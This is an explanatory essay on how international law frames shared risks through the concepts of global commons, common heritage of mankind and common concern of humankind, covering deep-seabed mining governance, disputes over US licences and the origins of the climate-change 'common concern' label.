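# Common concern, common heritage and global commons: how international law frames shared catastrophic risks

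## Sovereignty, consent and shared threats: the background

International law governs relations between states. Much of it concerns matters that two governments can settle between themselves, such as a border or the treatment of each other's diplomats. But there are also matters that no state can manage alone, where every state has a stake in what the others do. The high seas, the minerals of the deep seabed and the climate are established examples, and some lawyers now add the dangers of advanced technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Diplomats and scholars variously call such matters global commons, common heritage of mankind, common concern of humankind or global public goods.

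Catastrophic risks are risks of harm severe enough to kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, or to cripple civilisation. The usual examples are a large nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. No government can protect its population from such an event by acting only within its own borders. Whether a legal label such as "common concern" can help governments act together depends on how international law creates duties.

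### Sovereignty and consent

A sovereign state holds the highest legal authority in its territory and answers to no superior outside it. Under Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, all members are equal in this respect. Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". There is no world legislature, and new obligations generally bind a state because it has accepted them in some form.

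The main exception to the need for consent is the fifteen-member UN Security Council. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. When the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order them to cut trade or communications with a state, or take military action itself. These powers still rest on consent, since states accepted them when they joined the UN. Each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which have the largest nuclear arsenals, can also block any decision of substance, including one directed at itself.

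### Treaties, custom and preambles

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, and many treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. Customary international law is unwritten and consists of general state practice that states accept as legally required. Governments respected the immunity of ambassadors as custom long before they wrote it into a treaty. The difference in reach is important for shared threats. Starrenburg notes in *Striking a balance between local and global interests* (2024) that states can generally choose whether to join a treaty, whereas custom in principle binds all of them.

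Custom usually takes years of consistent practice to form, and on the prevailing view a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it. A small class of peremptory norms, which lawyers call *jus cogens*, binds even persistent objectors. These norms include the prohibition of torture, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. But under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the "international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises it as such. Georg Nolte (2017), in *The International Law Commission and Community Interests*, treats it as an open question whether this means the consent of states or leaves room for other voices.

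The legal force of a sentence in a treaty depends partly on where it appears. The preamble, which is the set of opening statements, guides interpretation but normally creates no duties itself; the numbered articles do that. In the preamble to the UN Charter, the founders declared themselves determined to "save succeeding generations from the scourge of war", but no court could hold a government in breach of that sentence. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another, so a state that invades its neighbour has breached it. The choice of verb also matters, because "shall" normally commits a state to more than "should". Treaties mention common concern mostly in their preambles.

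### What the General Assembly and the world court can do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size. Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter let the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations, which states may lawfully ignore. Its binding powers concern the running of the organisation, such as dividing the UN's expenses among the members. A member two full years behind with its payments normally loses its vote.

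A resolution can still have legal consequences in other ways. It records which governments accept a proposition, and lawyers may later cite that record as evidence of customary law. It can open treaty negotiations. The Assembly can also use a resolution to put a legal question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

That court decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. Disputes have made up over 80 per cent of its cases, according to a speech by one of its presidents, and its judgments in them bind the parties. States and individuals cannot request advisory opinions. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *What is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice?*, these opinions "are not legally binding", but the international law that the judges interpret in them is. A government therefore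 does not break the law merely by disregarding an opinion, but it may be in breach of the underlying rule if the judges have read the law correctly. The Court's own guidance adds that its opinions carry its authority and that states take them into account in practice. A few agreements, such as the convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, make an opinion binding in advance.

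The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 began with a campaign by law students from several Pacific island states. The government of Vanuatu took up the campaign, and the General Assembly put the question to the Court. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the vote has no immediate practical effect, but that courts have already cited the opinion, including one that found the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the inhabitants of the Caribbean island of Bonaire. According to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*, the resolution will probably serve as a reference point in future lawsuits.

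So the opinion has gained influence through judges, without new consent from governments. That influence is limited, because the opponents include the world's three largest oil producers and a majority of 141 cannot make them cut production.

### Duties between pairs of states

Lawyers have traditionally treated international obligations like private contracts. *Beyond Bilateralism* (Thin, 2019) describes a model in which one state owes another a certain conduct, the other has a matching right to it, and no third state is involved. Even a treaty with many parties often works as a bundle of such pairs. Nearly every state has joined the convention on diplomatic relations, yet if one country's police ransack a foreign embassy, the legal wrong is to the state that owns the embassy. Under the traditional model, only this "injured state" may demand that the wrongdoer stop and make amends. Reciprocity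 helps to keep such rules in force, because a government that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own diplomats at risk abroad.

Pollution can follow the same pattern. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland and timber in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. The damage had one source and one victim, and money could repair it.

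The model fails when a breach injures no particular state. Thin gives the example of a state that fails to protect internationally important wildlife on its own territory. It owes that protection to all parties to the biodiversity convention and injures none of them individually. The same is true of a government that abuses its own citizens. On a strictly bilateral view, such a state would be responsible in theory, but no other state would have the right to hold it to account.

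Reciprocity also fails against shared threats. A country that answers its neighbour's greenhouse gas emissions by raising its own only adds to the damage it suffers. Catastrophic risks also create a timing problem, because a state claims reparation after the harm, when there may be no functioning court and few survivors to compensate. Customary law does require states to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to other states or to shared areas, but that duty grew out of disputes between neighbours, like the one over the Trail smelter. For a catastrophic risk, states that have not yet been harmed would need a legal right to object while the dangerous activity is still going on.

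### Simma and the idea of community interests

The best-known account of how the law has responded comes from Bruno Simma, a German jurist and later a judge at the International Court of Justice, in his 1994 lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law. As Kingsbury and Donaldson (2011) summarise it in *From Bilateralism to Publicness in International Law*, Simma argued that international law was moving beyond consent-based relations between pairs of states towards an order that also serves an international community, and that it should go further in that direction.

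For Simma, a community interest exists where there is a consensus that states may not dispose of certain fundamental values as they please, either alone or by agreement among themselves. International law then treats respect for those values as "a matter of concern to all States", in the wording Starrenburg quotes.

Two decisions of the International Court of Justice show when such an interest has legal effect. In 1966 the court dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, because the two governments had no legal right of their own in the matter. Thin (2021), in *Community Interest and the International Public Legal Order*, concludes from that judgment that an interest gives rise to rights and duties only when a legal rule protects it. Four years later, in the *Barcelona Traction* case, the court accepted that all states have a legal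 interest in certain obligations. These *erga omnes* obligations are owed to the international community as a whole, so any state may object to a breach. For example, if one state attacks another, a third state that has lost nothing can now invoke the attacker's responsibility.

Simma also saw a paradox in states having to build protection for common interests on legal foundations designed for dealings between pairs of states. Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025) take this up in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, explaining that states currently have no general right to one another's cooperation on shared problems. Duties to cooperate exist only in particular fields, where states have consented to them or customary law imposes them. They add that governments have moved away from joint rules in recent years, and they cite wars of aggression and the race for climate subsidies.

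Nolte, writing as a member of the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, questions the story of progress. Nolte points out that states had rules against piracy and slavery at the height of the old system and set up joint regimes for shared rivers in the nineteenth century. A community interest, Nolte writes, "does not fall from the sky". Someone has to claim it, others have to accept it, and the rules on treaties and custom then determine whether the claim becomes law. In Nolte's account, the Commission has recognised some new duties that serve community interests but has mostly left the consent-based rules for making law unchanged.

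This corrects the history but does not remove the structural difficulty. The old rule on piracy allowed any state to seize pirates on the high seas, so a single navy could act alone. That approach is much harder to apply to a threat that can be prevented only if many states restrain themselves.

Besson, in *Community Interests in International Law*, objects to the contrast on different grounds. She argues that states are collective agents that can pursue global as well as domestic interests, rather than being selfish by nature, and that their consent is compatible with protecting community interests. These interests can also conflict with one another, and reasonable people will disagree about which should prevail. The critical scholars whom Starrenburg discusses go further and suspect that talk of universal interests often presents the views of a few powerful states as everyone's.

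Besson also warns that common concerns mainly produce collective responsibilities that nobody has divided up and that no state owes to anyone in particular. A government can agree that a problem is a common concern and still deny that any specific task falls to it. Human rights duties, by contrast, bind each state individually, and each state owes them to all the others.

### Public goods, common pools and free-riding

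Economists approach the same difficulty through incentives. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who passes, however many people there are. It is also hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, but each use leaves less for others, as with the fish in a village pond. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, like a householder who drives along a shared lane every morning but never helps to clear the snow from it.

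A global public good is a public good on the scale of the planet. Thin's examples are protecting the global environment and maintaining international peace. A single problem can involve both a public good and a resource that runs down with use. A stable climate is a public good, while the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is more like the second kind.

Free-riding is harder to stop between states than in a village, because there is no council to charge those who don't contribute. In *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*, Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014) attribute the weakness of climate policy partly to governments that avoid commitments and hope to benefit from measures others take. They add that the costs are uncertain, that the benefits come long after the expense, and that countries do not face the same danger. Low-lying islands may be highly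 vulnerable, while some countries at high latitudes might gain from warming.

Protection from catastrophic risk has the features of a public good. If a group of states prevents an engineered pandemic, states that contributed nothing are just as safe. States are also tempted to develop dangerous technologies, because they keep much of the profit or military advantage but share the danger with everyone else.

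The four labels approach this problem from different sides, and two of them are legal terms in the strict sense.

| Label | What it attaches to | Legal or economic term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global commons | A place: an area or system beyond any state's territory | Used in both fields; no single legal status | The high seas |
| Common heritage of mankind | A resource that no state may appropriate | Legal | Minerals of the deep seabed |
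| Common concern of humankind | A problem that affects all states and needs joint action | Legal | Climate change |
| Global public good | A benefit open to all countries | Economic | International peace |

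## Global commons and common heritage: rules for places and resources

Roman lawyers held that some things are open to everyone and can have no owner. The *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, a sixth-century textbook, lists the air, running water, the sea and the seashore. Lawyers call such a thing *res communis*. They contrast it with *res nullius*, a thing that has no owner yet and goes to whoever takes it first, such as a wild animal. Both categories can apply in the same place. No state can own the high seas, but a fish there belongs to the crew that catches it.

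"Global commons" is the modern, looser term for areas or systems beyond any state's territory. The high seas and outer space are the standard cases, and some writers add Antarctica and the atmosphere. Some governments distrust the term because it seems to imply collective control. In an April 2020 executive order, President Trump declared that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons, although the country is party to a treaty that bars states from claiming the Moon.

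### Open access on the high seas

The main rules for the oceans are in the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1982. Article 89 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas. Article 87 leaves all states free to sail, fly, fish, lay cables and do research there, with due regard for the interests of other states. The Convention also requires states to cooperate in conserving fish, but it sets no catch limits itself.

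The central Bering Sea is an example of what can follow. It contains a pocket of high seas between the American and Russian fishing zones, where trawlers from several countries fished for pollock in the 1980s. Their catch fell from about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000 tonnes in 1992. The four distant fishing nations (China, Japan, Poland and South Korea) and the two coastal states then suspended fishing, and in 1994 they signed a convention under which they set any catch limit together and put observers on the boats. Three decades later, the pollock had still not recovered enough to reopen the fishery.

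Before the suspension, access was open and each government decided how many boats to send. Afterwards the six states managed the stock jointly, although nobody owned the water or the fish. The weakness of such arrangements is that they do not bind states that stay outside them. A 1995 UN agreement on migratory fish stocks is meant to address this by reserving access to a managed fishery for states that accept the fishery's rules, but it too binds only the states that have joined it.

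### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of overuse in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science*. He asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal, while all the herders share the damage to the grass.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra cow gains its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group loses 1. The same is true for every herder, but if all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2. With *n* users, a private gain *b* and total damage *c*, an extra cow benefits its owner whenever *b* is greater than *c/n* and harms the group whenever *b* is less than *c*. The range of *b* in which both are true widens as *n* grows.

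Hardin blamed the freedom of the seas for driving fish and whales towards extinction. He saw two ways to prevent such overuse, private property or coercion that the users agree to impose on themselves. Governments have since adopted something close to private property. The 1982 Convention gives coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, which took most of the world's fish catch out of the commons.

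Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, replied that users often manage a commons themselves, without a private owner or a central government. *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases that had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. The arrangements that survived had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules the users could change, and monitoring with penalties that started small. Hardin later conceded that his argument applied to an *unmanaged* commons.

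It is less clear how far this applies to states. Ostrom and four colleagues warned in *Science* in 1999 that global commons involve far more users with less in common, that treaties need the consent of each government, and that there is only one planet to experiment on. Törbel could also exclude outsiders from its pasture, whereas freedom of access to the high seas means that in principle no one can be excluded.

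### Pardo's speech

Common heritage began as an attempt to set rules for a commons before anyone could exploit it. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, addressed a committee of the General Assembly on the deep seabed. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he began with the suspicions of a US congressman, who had asked "why the rush?" and wanted to know who had prompted Malta to raise the subject.

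Pardo argued that technology was moving faster than the law. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the seabed as far out as the depth of water allowed them to exploit it, so better equipment could push the boundary outwards. Pardo expected the leading powers to compete for the ocean floor in a scramble larger than the colonial one in Africa and Asia. He thought "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer", and the arms race would spread to the seabed.

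The seabed also seemed to hold great wealth. Manganese nodules, potato-like lumps of metal ore, cover parts of the ocean floor. Pardo cited estimates that those in the Pacific alone held enough copper for 6,000 years of world consumption and enough nickel for 150,000. Developing countries based their hopes for a share on figures like these.

The phrase predates Pardo's speech, in which he read out a resolution by a conference of lawyers who had called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind" a few months earlier. Malta's proposal concerned the seabed rather than the water above it, and included an international agency to administer the minerals. In 1970 the General Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted in favour.

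### The elements of common heritage

The 1982 Convention turned the declaration into treaty law. It calls the international seabed "the Area" and sets out the core rules in Part XI, Section 2, *Principles Governing the Area*. Article 136 reads in full: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Lawyers usually divide the concept into five elements.

Article 137 bars states, companies and individuals from claiming any part of the Area or its resources, and it forbids recognition of such claims. A company can own minerals from the Area only after recovering them under the rules of Part XI. By contrast, a trawler's owner doesn't need an international body's permission to own fish caught on the high seas.

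**Common management.** The same article vests all rights to the resources in "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf, much as a trustee would. This is the largest departure from *res communis*, under which nobody manages the sea and each user acts for itself.

**Shared benefits.** Under Article 140, activities in the Area must benefit mankind as a whole, including landlocked countries, with particular regard for developing states and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The Authority must arrange for the financial gains to be shared equitably, but the article contains no formula for this.

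Article 141 reserves the Area for peaceful purposes. Lawyers disagree about whether such wording excludes all military activity or only aggression. An earlier treaty specifically bans nuclear weapons on the seabed. Odunton (2012), then the head of the Authority, counts that treaty among the results of Pardo's speech.

The principles in Part XI do not mention future generations. Lawyers infer a duty to care for them from the word "heritage" and from Article 145, which requires effective protection of the marine environment from mining. This duty is therefore the least developed element of common heritage in the text, although it is the closest to the concerns behind catastrophic risk.

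The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, explicitly requires states to pay due regard to the interests of present and future generations (Article 4). Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and commits the parties to setting up an international regime to govern exploitation when it is about to become feasible. They have not yet created a body to manage the resources. Fewer than twenty states belong to the agreement. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024. Since 2015, US law has let American companies own what they extract in space. The agreement has therefore had little influence on the states that could mine the Moon.

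### How the Seabed Authority works

The Authority began work in 1994 and is based in Kingston, Jamaica. It has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). All members sit in the Assembly. A 36-member Council makes most of the decisions on mining, with advice from a Legal and Technical Commission of experts. The Convention also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority, but the members have not yet made it fully operational.

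A company that wants to explore for nodules first needs a member state to sponsor it. That state must take the measures necessary to make the company comply, and if it has taken them, it is not liable under Article 139 for the company's failures. The company then proposes an area large enough for two mines of roughly equal value. The Authority gives the company one half and reserves the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company does not know which half it will receive, it has little reason to offer a poor one.

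The reserved areas have not worked quite as intended. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsor the companies NORI and TOML, which hold exploration contracts in these areas. Both companies are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two states can earn fees and royalties, but a foreign investor controls the projects.

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not authorised any mining, because its members have not finished the regulations. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave them two years to finish, but they missed the deadline, and the talks will continue into 2027. So there are still no mining profits to share, nearly sixty years after Pardo's speech. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium until scientists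 know more about the environmental risks, the same campaign group reports.

### Why industrial states resisted

The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. They objected mostly to Part XI. Mining companies would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, their future competitor, and the Authority could have capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council. A later conference could also have changed the system by a three-quarters majority and bound states that disagreed, which was hard to reconcile with the principle of consent.

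Several industrial states passed their own seabed-mining laws in the early 1980s and agreed to respect one another's licences. By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had few contributors and hardly any potential miners.

The 1994 agreement on the implementation of Part XI resolved this by rewriting much of the system. It prevails wherever the two texts conflict.

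| Issue | Part XI as adopted in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Production | The Authority can impose ceilings | No ceilings; trade rules limit subsidies |
| The Enterprise | States must finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts with joint ventures |
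| Council votes | No group of major investors or consumers can block a decision alone | A majority in any of several interest groups can block a decision |
| Later changes | A review conference can bind dissenting states | Ordinary amendment rules apply |

The agreement also reserved a Council seat for the United States if it joined. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and others ratified. President Clinton signed, but the US Senate has never approved either treaty.

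The agreement left Articles 136, 137 and 140 unchanged, so it kept the common heritage principle but gave up much of the redistribution. In *Cries of the Sea*, the legal scholar Peter Payoyo argues that it helped the industrialised countries gain control of the Authority, which is a fair description of the voting rules. But the earlier version had not produced a working institution that included those countries, and benefit sharing depends on someone being willing to mine.

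### The dispute over American licences

The United States maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas. Congress wrote this position into the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the seabed in international waters while disclaiming sovereignty over it. The law had little practical effect for decades. In April 2025, Executive Order 14285 directed federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, and The Metals Company soon announced that it would seek to mine through its US subsidiary (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

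Other companies have followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, a Mongabay analysis that The Maritime Executive published in October 2026, covers the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Companies there have obtained or applied for American rights over an area about half the size of what the Authority has designated for mining. Some claims overlap with the Authority's contracts, its reserved areas, or one another. When the analysis was published, commercial mining had not begun anywhere in the world.

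NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, the first such step under the current administration. Conservation groups sued on 30 September because the agency had not released the documents for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and its commercial recovery permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, Tomassoni (2026) reports that the separate leases the US government awarded in November cover 31.5 million acres of US federal waters, where Part XI does not apply.

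The United States has not joined the Convention, so the legality of the American licences depends on whether the common heritage ban on appropriation in Article 137 is also customary law. Those who think it is cite the 1970 declaration and the Authority's near-universal membership. The United States can answer that the declaration was a recommendation and that it has objected to the Authority's monopoly since before the Convention existed. No international court has decided the point. According to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026), the Authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive mandate in July 2026 and discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court the Convention set up for the Area, for an advisory opinion on activities outside the treaty.

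The effect on other countries may matter sooner. Members of the Convention must not recognise rights to minerals recovered outside Part XI, and they must ensure that their own nationals comply with that Part. The Metals Company's mining ship belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a member of the Convention. A government in Switzerland's position could face legal claims even if the United States does not.

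The Authority's Council has also asked for an inquiry into whether its contractors are breaking their obligations. NORI and TOML responded by bringing the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect due process. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) concludes that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role. At its July session the Council then extended a disputed exploration contract and postponed the mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

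The subsidiaries went to court to protect their position under the Authority while their parent company applied to Washington, which suggests that rights granted by the Authority are still valuable. Those rights are exclusive and recognised by 171 states, which matters to a miner and its lenders. An American licence keeps other American companies away, but it cannot oblige a Chinese company to stay out of the same area. The Authority's advantage will shrink if a US licensee mines and sells its nodules without consequences.

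### Genes from the high seas and the human genome

Part XI covers only minerals, so it leaves out genetic material from deep-sea organisms, which can be useful for medicines and industrial enzymes. States argued for years over whether common heritage or the freedom of the high seas should apply to this material. The 2023 agreement on high-seas biodiversity, in force since January 2026, includes both. Article 7(b) lists the "principle of the common heritage of humankind" among those that guide the parties, and Article 7(c) lists the freedom of marine scientific research together with other freedoms of the high seas. An attempt to add common concern to the agreement failed.

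The agreement bars states from claiming sovereignty over these genetic resources, but it does not create a licensing body like the Seabed Authority. Scientists notify a shared information system before and after they collect samples. Developed parties pay into a fund each year, at a rate linked to their contributions to the agreement's budget, whether or not their companies have used any of the material. One advantage is that nobody has to trace each use. Once a laboratory has published a gene sequence, anyone can copy it, so a manager cannot control access as it could with a mine.

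The idea of common heritage is harder to apply to the human genome. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a declaration that calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". Earlier drafts had used the full common heritage formula. The qualification helped to avoid suggesting that humanity collectively owns something that is in every person's cells. Under Article 4, the genome in its natural state "shall not give rise to financial gains".

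The declaration is not binding and gives no institution the power to manage anything. When patents on human genes became controversial, national law determined the outcome. In 2013 the US Supreme Court, applying American patent law, held that Myriad Genetics could not patent two naturally occurring genes linked to breast cancer, although it allowed patents on DNA copies made in a laboratory. European law, by contrast, allows a patent on an isolated gene even if its structure is identical to the natural one.

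Open access to the sequence came mainly from the scientists. In 1996 the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project agreed to release their data within 24 hours. The openly available sequence is closer to a global public good than to common heritage, because open access does not damage information through overuse as it does a pasture.

### What common heritage needs in order to work

Common heritage requires a resource that states can identify, so that a treaty can specify where the regime begins. Nodules on a mapped seabed easily meet this condition. The benefit must also be excludable, meaning that a manager can withhold it from those who break the rules. Otherwise the manager has nothing to license or charge for, and no revenue to share. Finally, the states able to exploit the resource must accept the manager. The Moon Agreement fails this condition, as did the 1946 American plan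 for international ownership of dangerous atomic energy activities. Most industrial states have accepted the Seabed Authority, but the United States has not, which is why the Authority's rules are now under strain.

These conditions limit the concept's use against catastrophic risks, because a pandemic, unlike nickel, provides no benefit for governments to share, and no manager could withhold protection against it. Common heritage could at most apply to something valuable connected with the danger, as in proposals to treat artificial intelligence as a heritage of humankind. Malta tried to extend the concept to the climate in 1988, but the General Assembly chose "common concern" instead.

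## Common concern of humankind: origin, meaning and limits

Common concern applies to a problem rather than a resource. Similar wording is older than the legal label. The 1946 whaling convention refers to a "common interest" in restoring whale stocks (Lothian, 2021, *Forget Me Not*), and in 1949 the United States and Costa Rica described tuna in the eastern Pacific as being "of common concern" to them. Those phrases described the interests of particular treaty parties. The idea of a problem that concerns all of humanity entered international law through Malta's request about the climate.

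### Malta's request and Resolution 43/53

David Attard, a law professor who advised the Maltese government, wrote in the law journal Id-Dritt (1989) that ministers agreed in August 1988 to raise the issue of climate at the United Nations. On 9 September, Malta's ambassador sent the Secretary-General a *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988), which sought a "declaration proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind".

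Malta changed its wording before other governments had negotiated over it. On 24 October the foreign minister, Vincent Tabone, opened the General Assembly's debate by calling climate change a common concern of mankind, "a corollary of the common heritage doctrine". He wanted a conservation strategy that borders could not restrict, but accepted that each state could use the climate within its territory for its own development. A dozen other countries spoke and all supported the call to action, according to Climate Home News.

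Malta submitted a draft resolution two days later. It kept the old phrase in its title, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), but its first numbered paragraph already called climate change a common concern. By 18 November Malta had produced a more cautious version, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). This version replaced "urgent action" with "necessary and timely action" and described the economic and social consequences as only "potentially severe".

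The position of the word "possible" also mattered. The first draft asked for a review of elements "for possible inclusion in a future international convention". According to Attard, several delegations, including those of Britain and the United States, could not accept a text that implied the Assembly had approved such a convention. The final text therefore refers to a "possible future international convention".

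The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 43/53 without a vote on 6 December 1988. In its first paragraph, member states recognised climate change as a common concern because climate is "an essential condition which sustains life on earth". They also endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked for a review, through the panel, of the science, the possible responses and the elements of a treaty. They did not commit to cutting emissions. An article in an American law journal, *Standing to challenge human endeavors that could change the climate*, called the resolution "ultrasoft law" but gave it some legal significance because states had adopted it by consensus after serious discussion.

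The University of Malta's *A Legal Doctrine owing its origins to the Department of International Law* credits Attard with formulating the idea and lists the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion among the rulings that refer to it.

### Why states preferred "concern"

The deep seabed was outside every state's territory, so governments could declare it common heritage without giving up anything they already held. But the climate depends on power stations, farms and forests inside national borders, and each state has sovereignty over the air above its land. Common Home of Humanity, a campaign group that wants a stable climate legally recognised as common heritage, says Malta's original proposal failed because lawyers had no way to describe a planetary system separately from the territories it passes through.

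In February 1989 Canada hosted a meeting of legal experts in Ottawa and proposed a broad convention on the atmosphere. Attard reports that several participants resisted because they feared negotiations as protracted as those on the law of the sea, where states had long quarrelled over seabed mining. They wanted a narrower treaty on the climate.

The biodiversity talks of 1988 to 1990 provide the most direct evidence of what governments disliked about common heritage. According to Lothian, some delegates thought it would bring duties to share benefits, and others saw a threat to states' sovereignty over their natural resources. Most preferred an expression such as "common interest or concern". Countries with rich forests had good reason to agree, since a heritage regime could have given outsiders a claim to resources those countries already controlled.

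"Concern" implied less about property than "heritage" did, but not everyone found it less intrusive. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said in December 1988 that the idea had "scared" him. He had found common heritage easier to accept, because common concern might allow everyone to "poke into pie of everybody else". Common heritage, as applied to the seabed, covers areas outside national borders, whereas common concern gives other states an interest in what a government does at home. Malta's prime minister, Eddie Fenech Adami, welcomed that prospect and hoped for a new principle that would let the international community concern itself with harmful activities inside a state's borders.

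Attard was more careful. He cited a 1923 opinion in which the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that the limits of domestic jurisdiction depend on "the development of international relations". Human rights had already moved beyond those limits, and Attard thought climate change might follow, but that it was "premature" to say it had. Scientists first had to settle the main questions about warming, and governments had to agree on how to fund action in developing countries. The IPCC has since done much to settle the scientific questions, but governments still argue about funding.

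### What the UNEP experts made of it

UNEP convened a group of lawyers at the University of Malta from 13 to 15 December 1990 to work out what the phrase meant. Attard edited the proceedings, *The Meeting of the Group of Legal Experts to Examine the Concept* (1991). The annexes include a note by Tolba and extracts from decisions of the International Court of Justice and from declarations that governments and experts had made in Ottawa, The Hague, Brasilia, Langkawi and Noordwijk. Attard and Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian jurist who later became a judge at the Court, wrote the report of the discussions. The group met again in 1991.

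The experts moved the emphasis from sharing the profits of a resource to sharing the burdens of protection. They gave the concept a temporal dimension, because future generations have a stake, and a social one, because businesses and citizens would have to take part as well as governments. They also thought the concept could apply beyond the climate, for example to the loss of species.

If common concern mainly means sharing costs, it gives less licence to interfere than Tolba had first feared. Ahmad and Bogdanova cite Tolba's note among the works that connect the concept to a duty to cooperate, and a later United Nations expert group also placed the concept under that duty. The experts could only advise, so governments still had to decide where the phrase would appear in a treaty and what consequences it would have.

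The elements Malta proposed to the IPCC for a climate treaty put common concern in the substantive articles, alongside a human right not to suffer the adverse effects of climate change. They also required states that could not settle a dispute to accept a binding decision. In 1992 the negotiators put common concern in the preamble instead and left out both the human right and the general requirement of binding settlement.

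### Where the treaties use the label

Five treaties use some form of the phrase "common concern of humankind" in their preambles. They cover four subjects, because two of them are about the climate.

| Treaty | What the preamble identifies as the concern | What remains under national control |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) | "Change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects" | Natural resources and national environmental policy |
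| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | The "conservation of biological diversity" | Biological resources and access to their genes |
| International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (2001) | Plant genetic resources for food and agriculture | Sovereign rights over these resources, including the power to decide access |
| Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage (2003) | Safeguarding humanity's intangible cultural heritage | Protection of living traditions within each country |
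| Paris Agreement (2015) | Climate change | The content of each party's emissions target |

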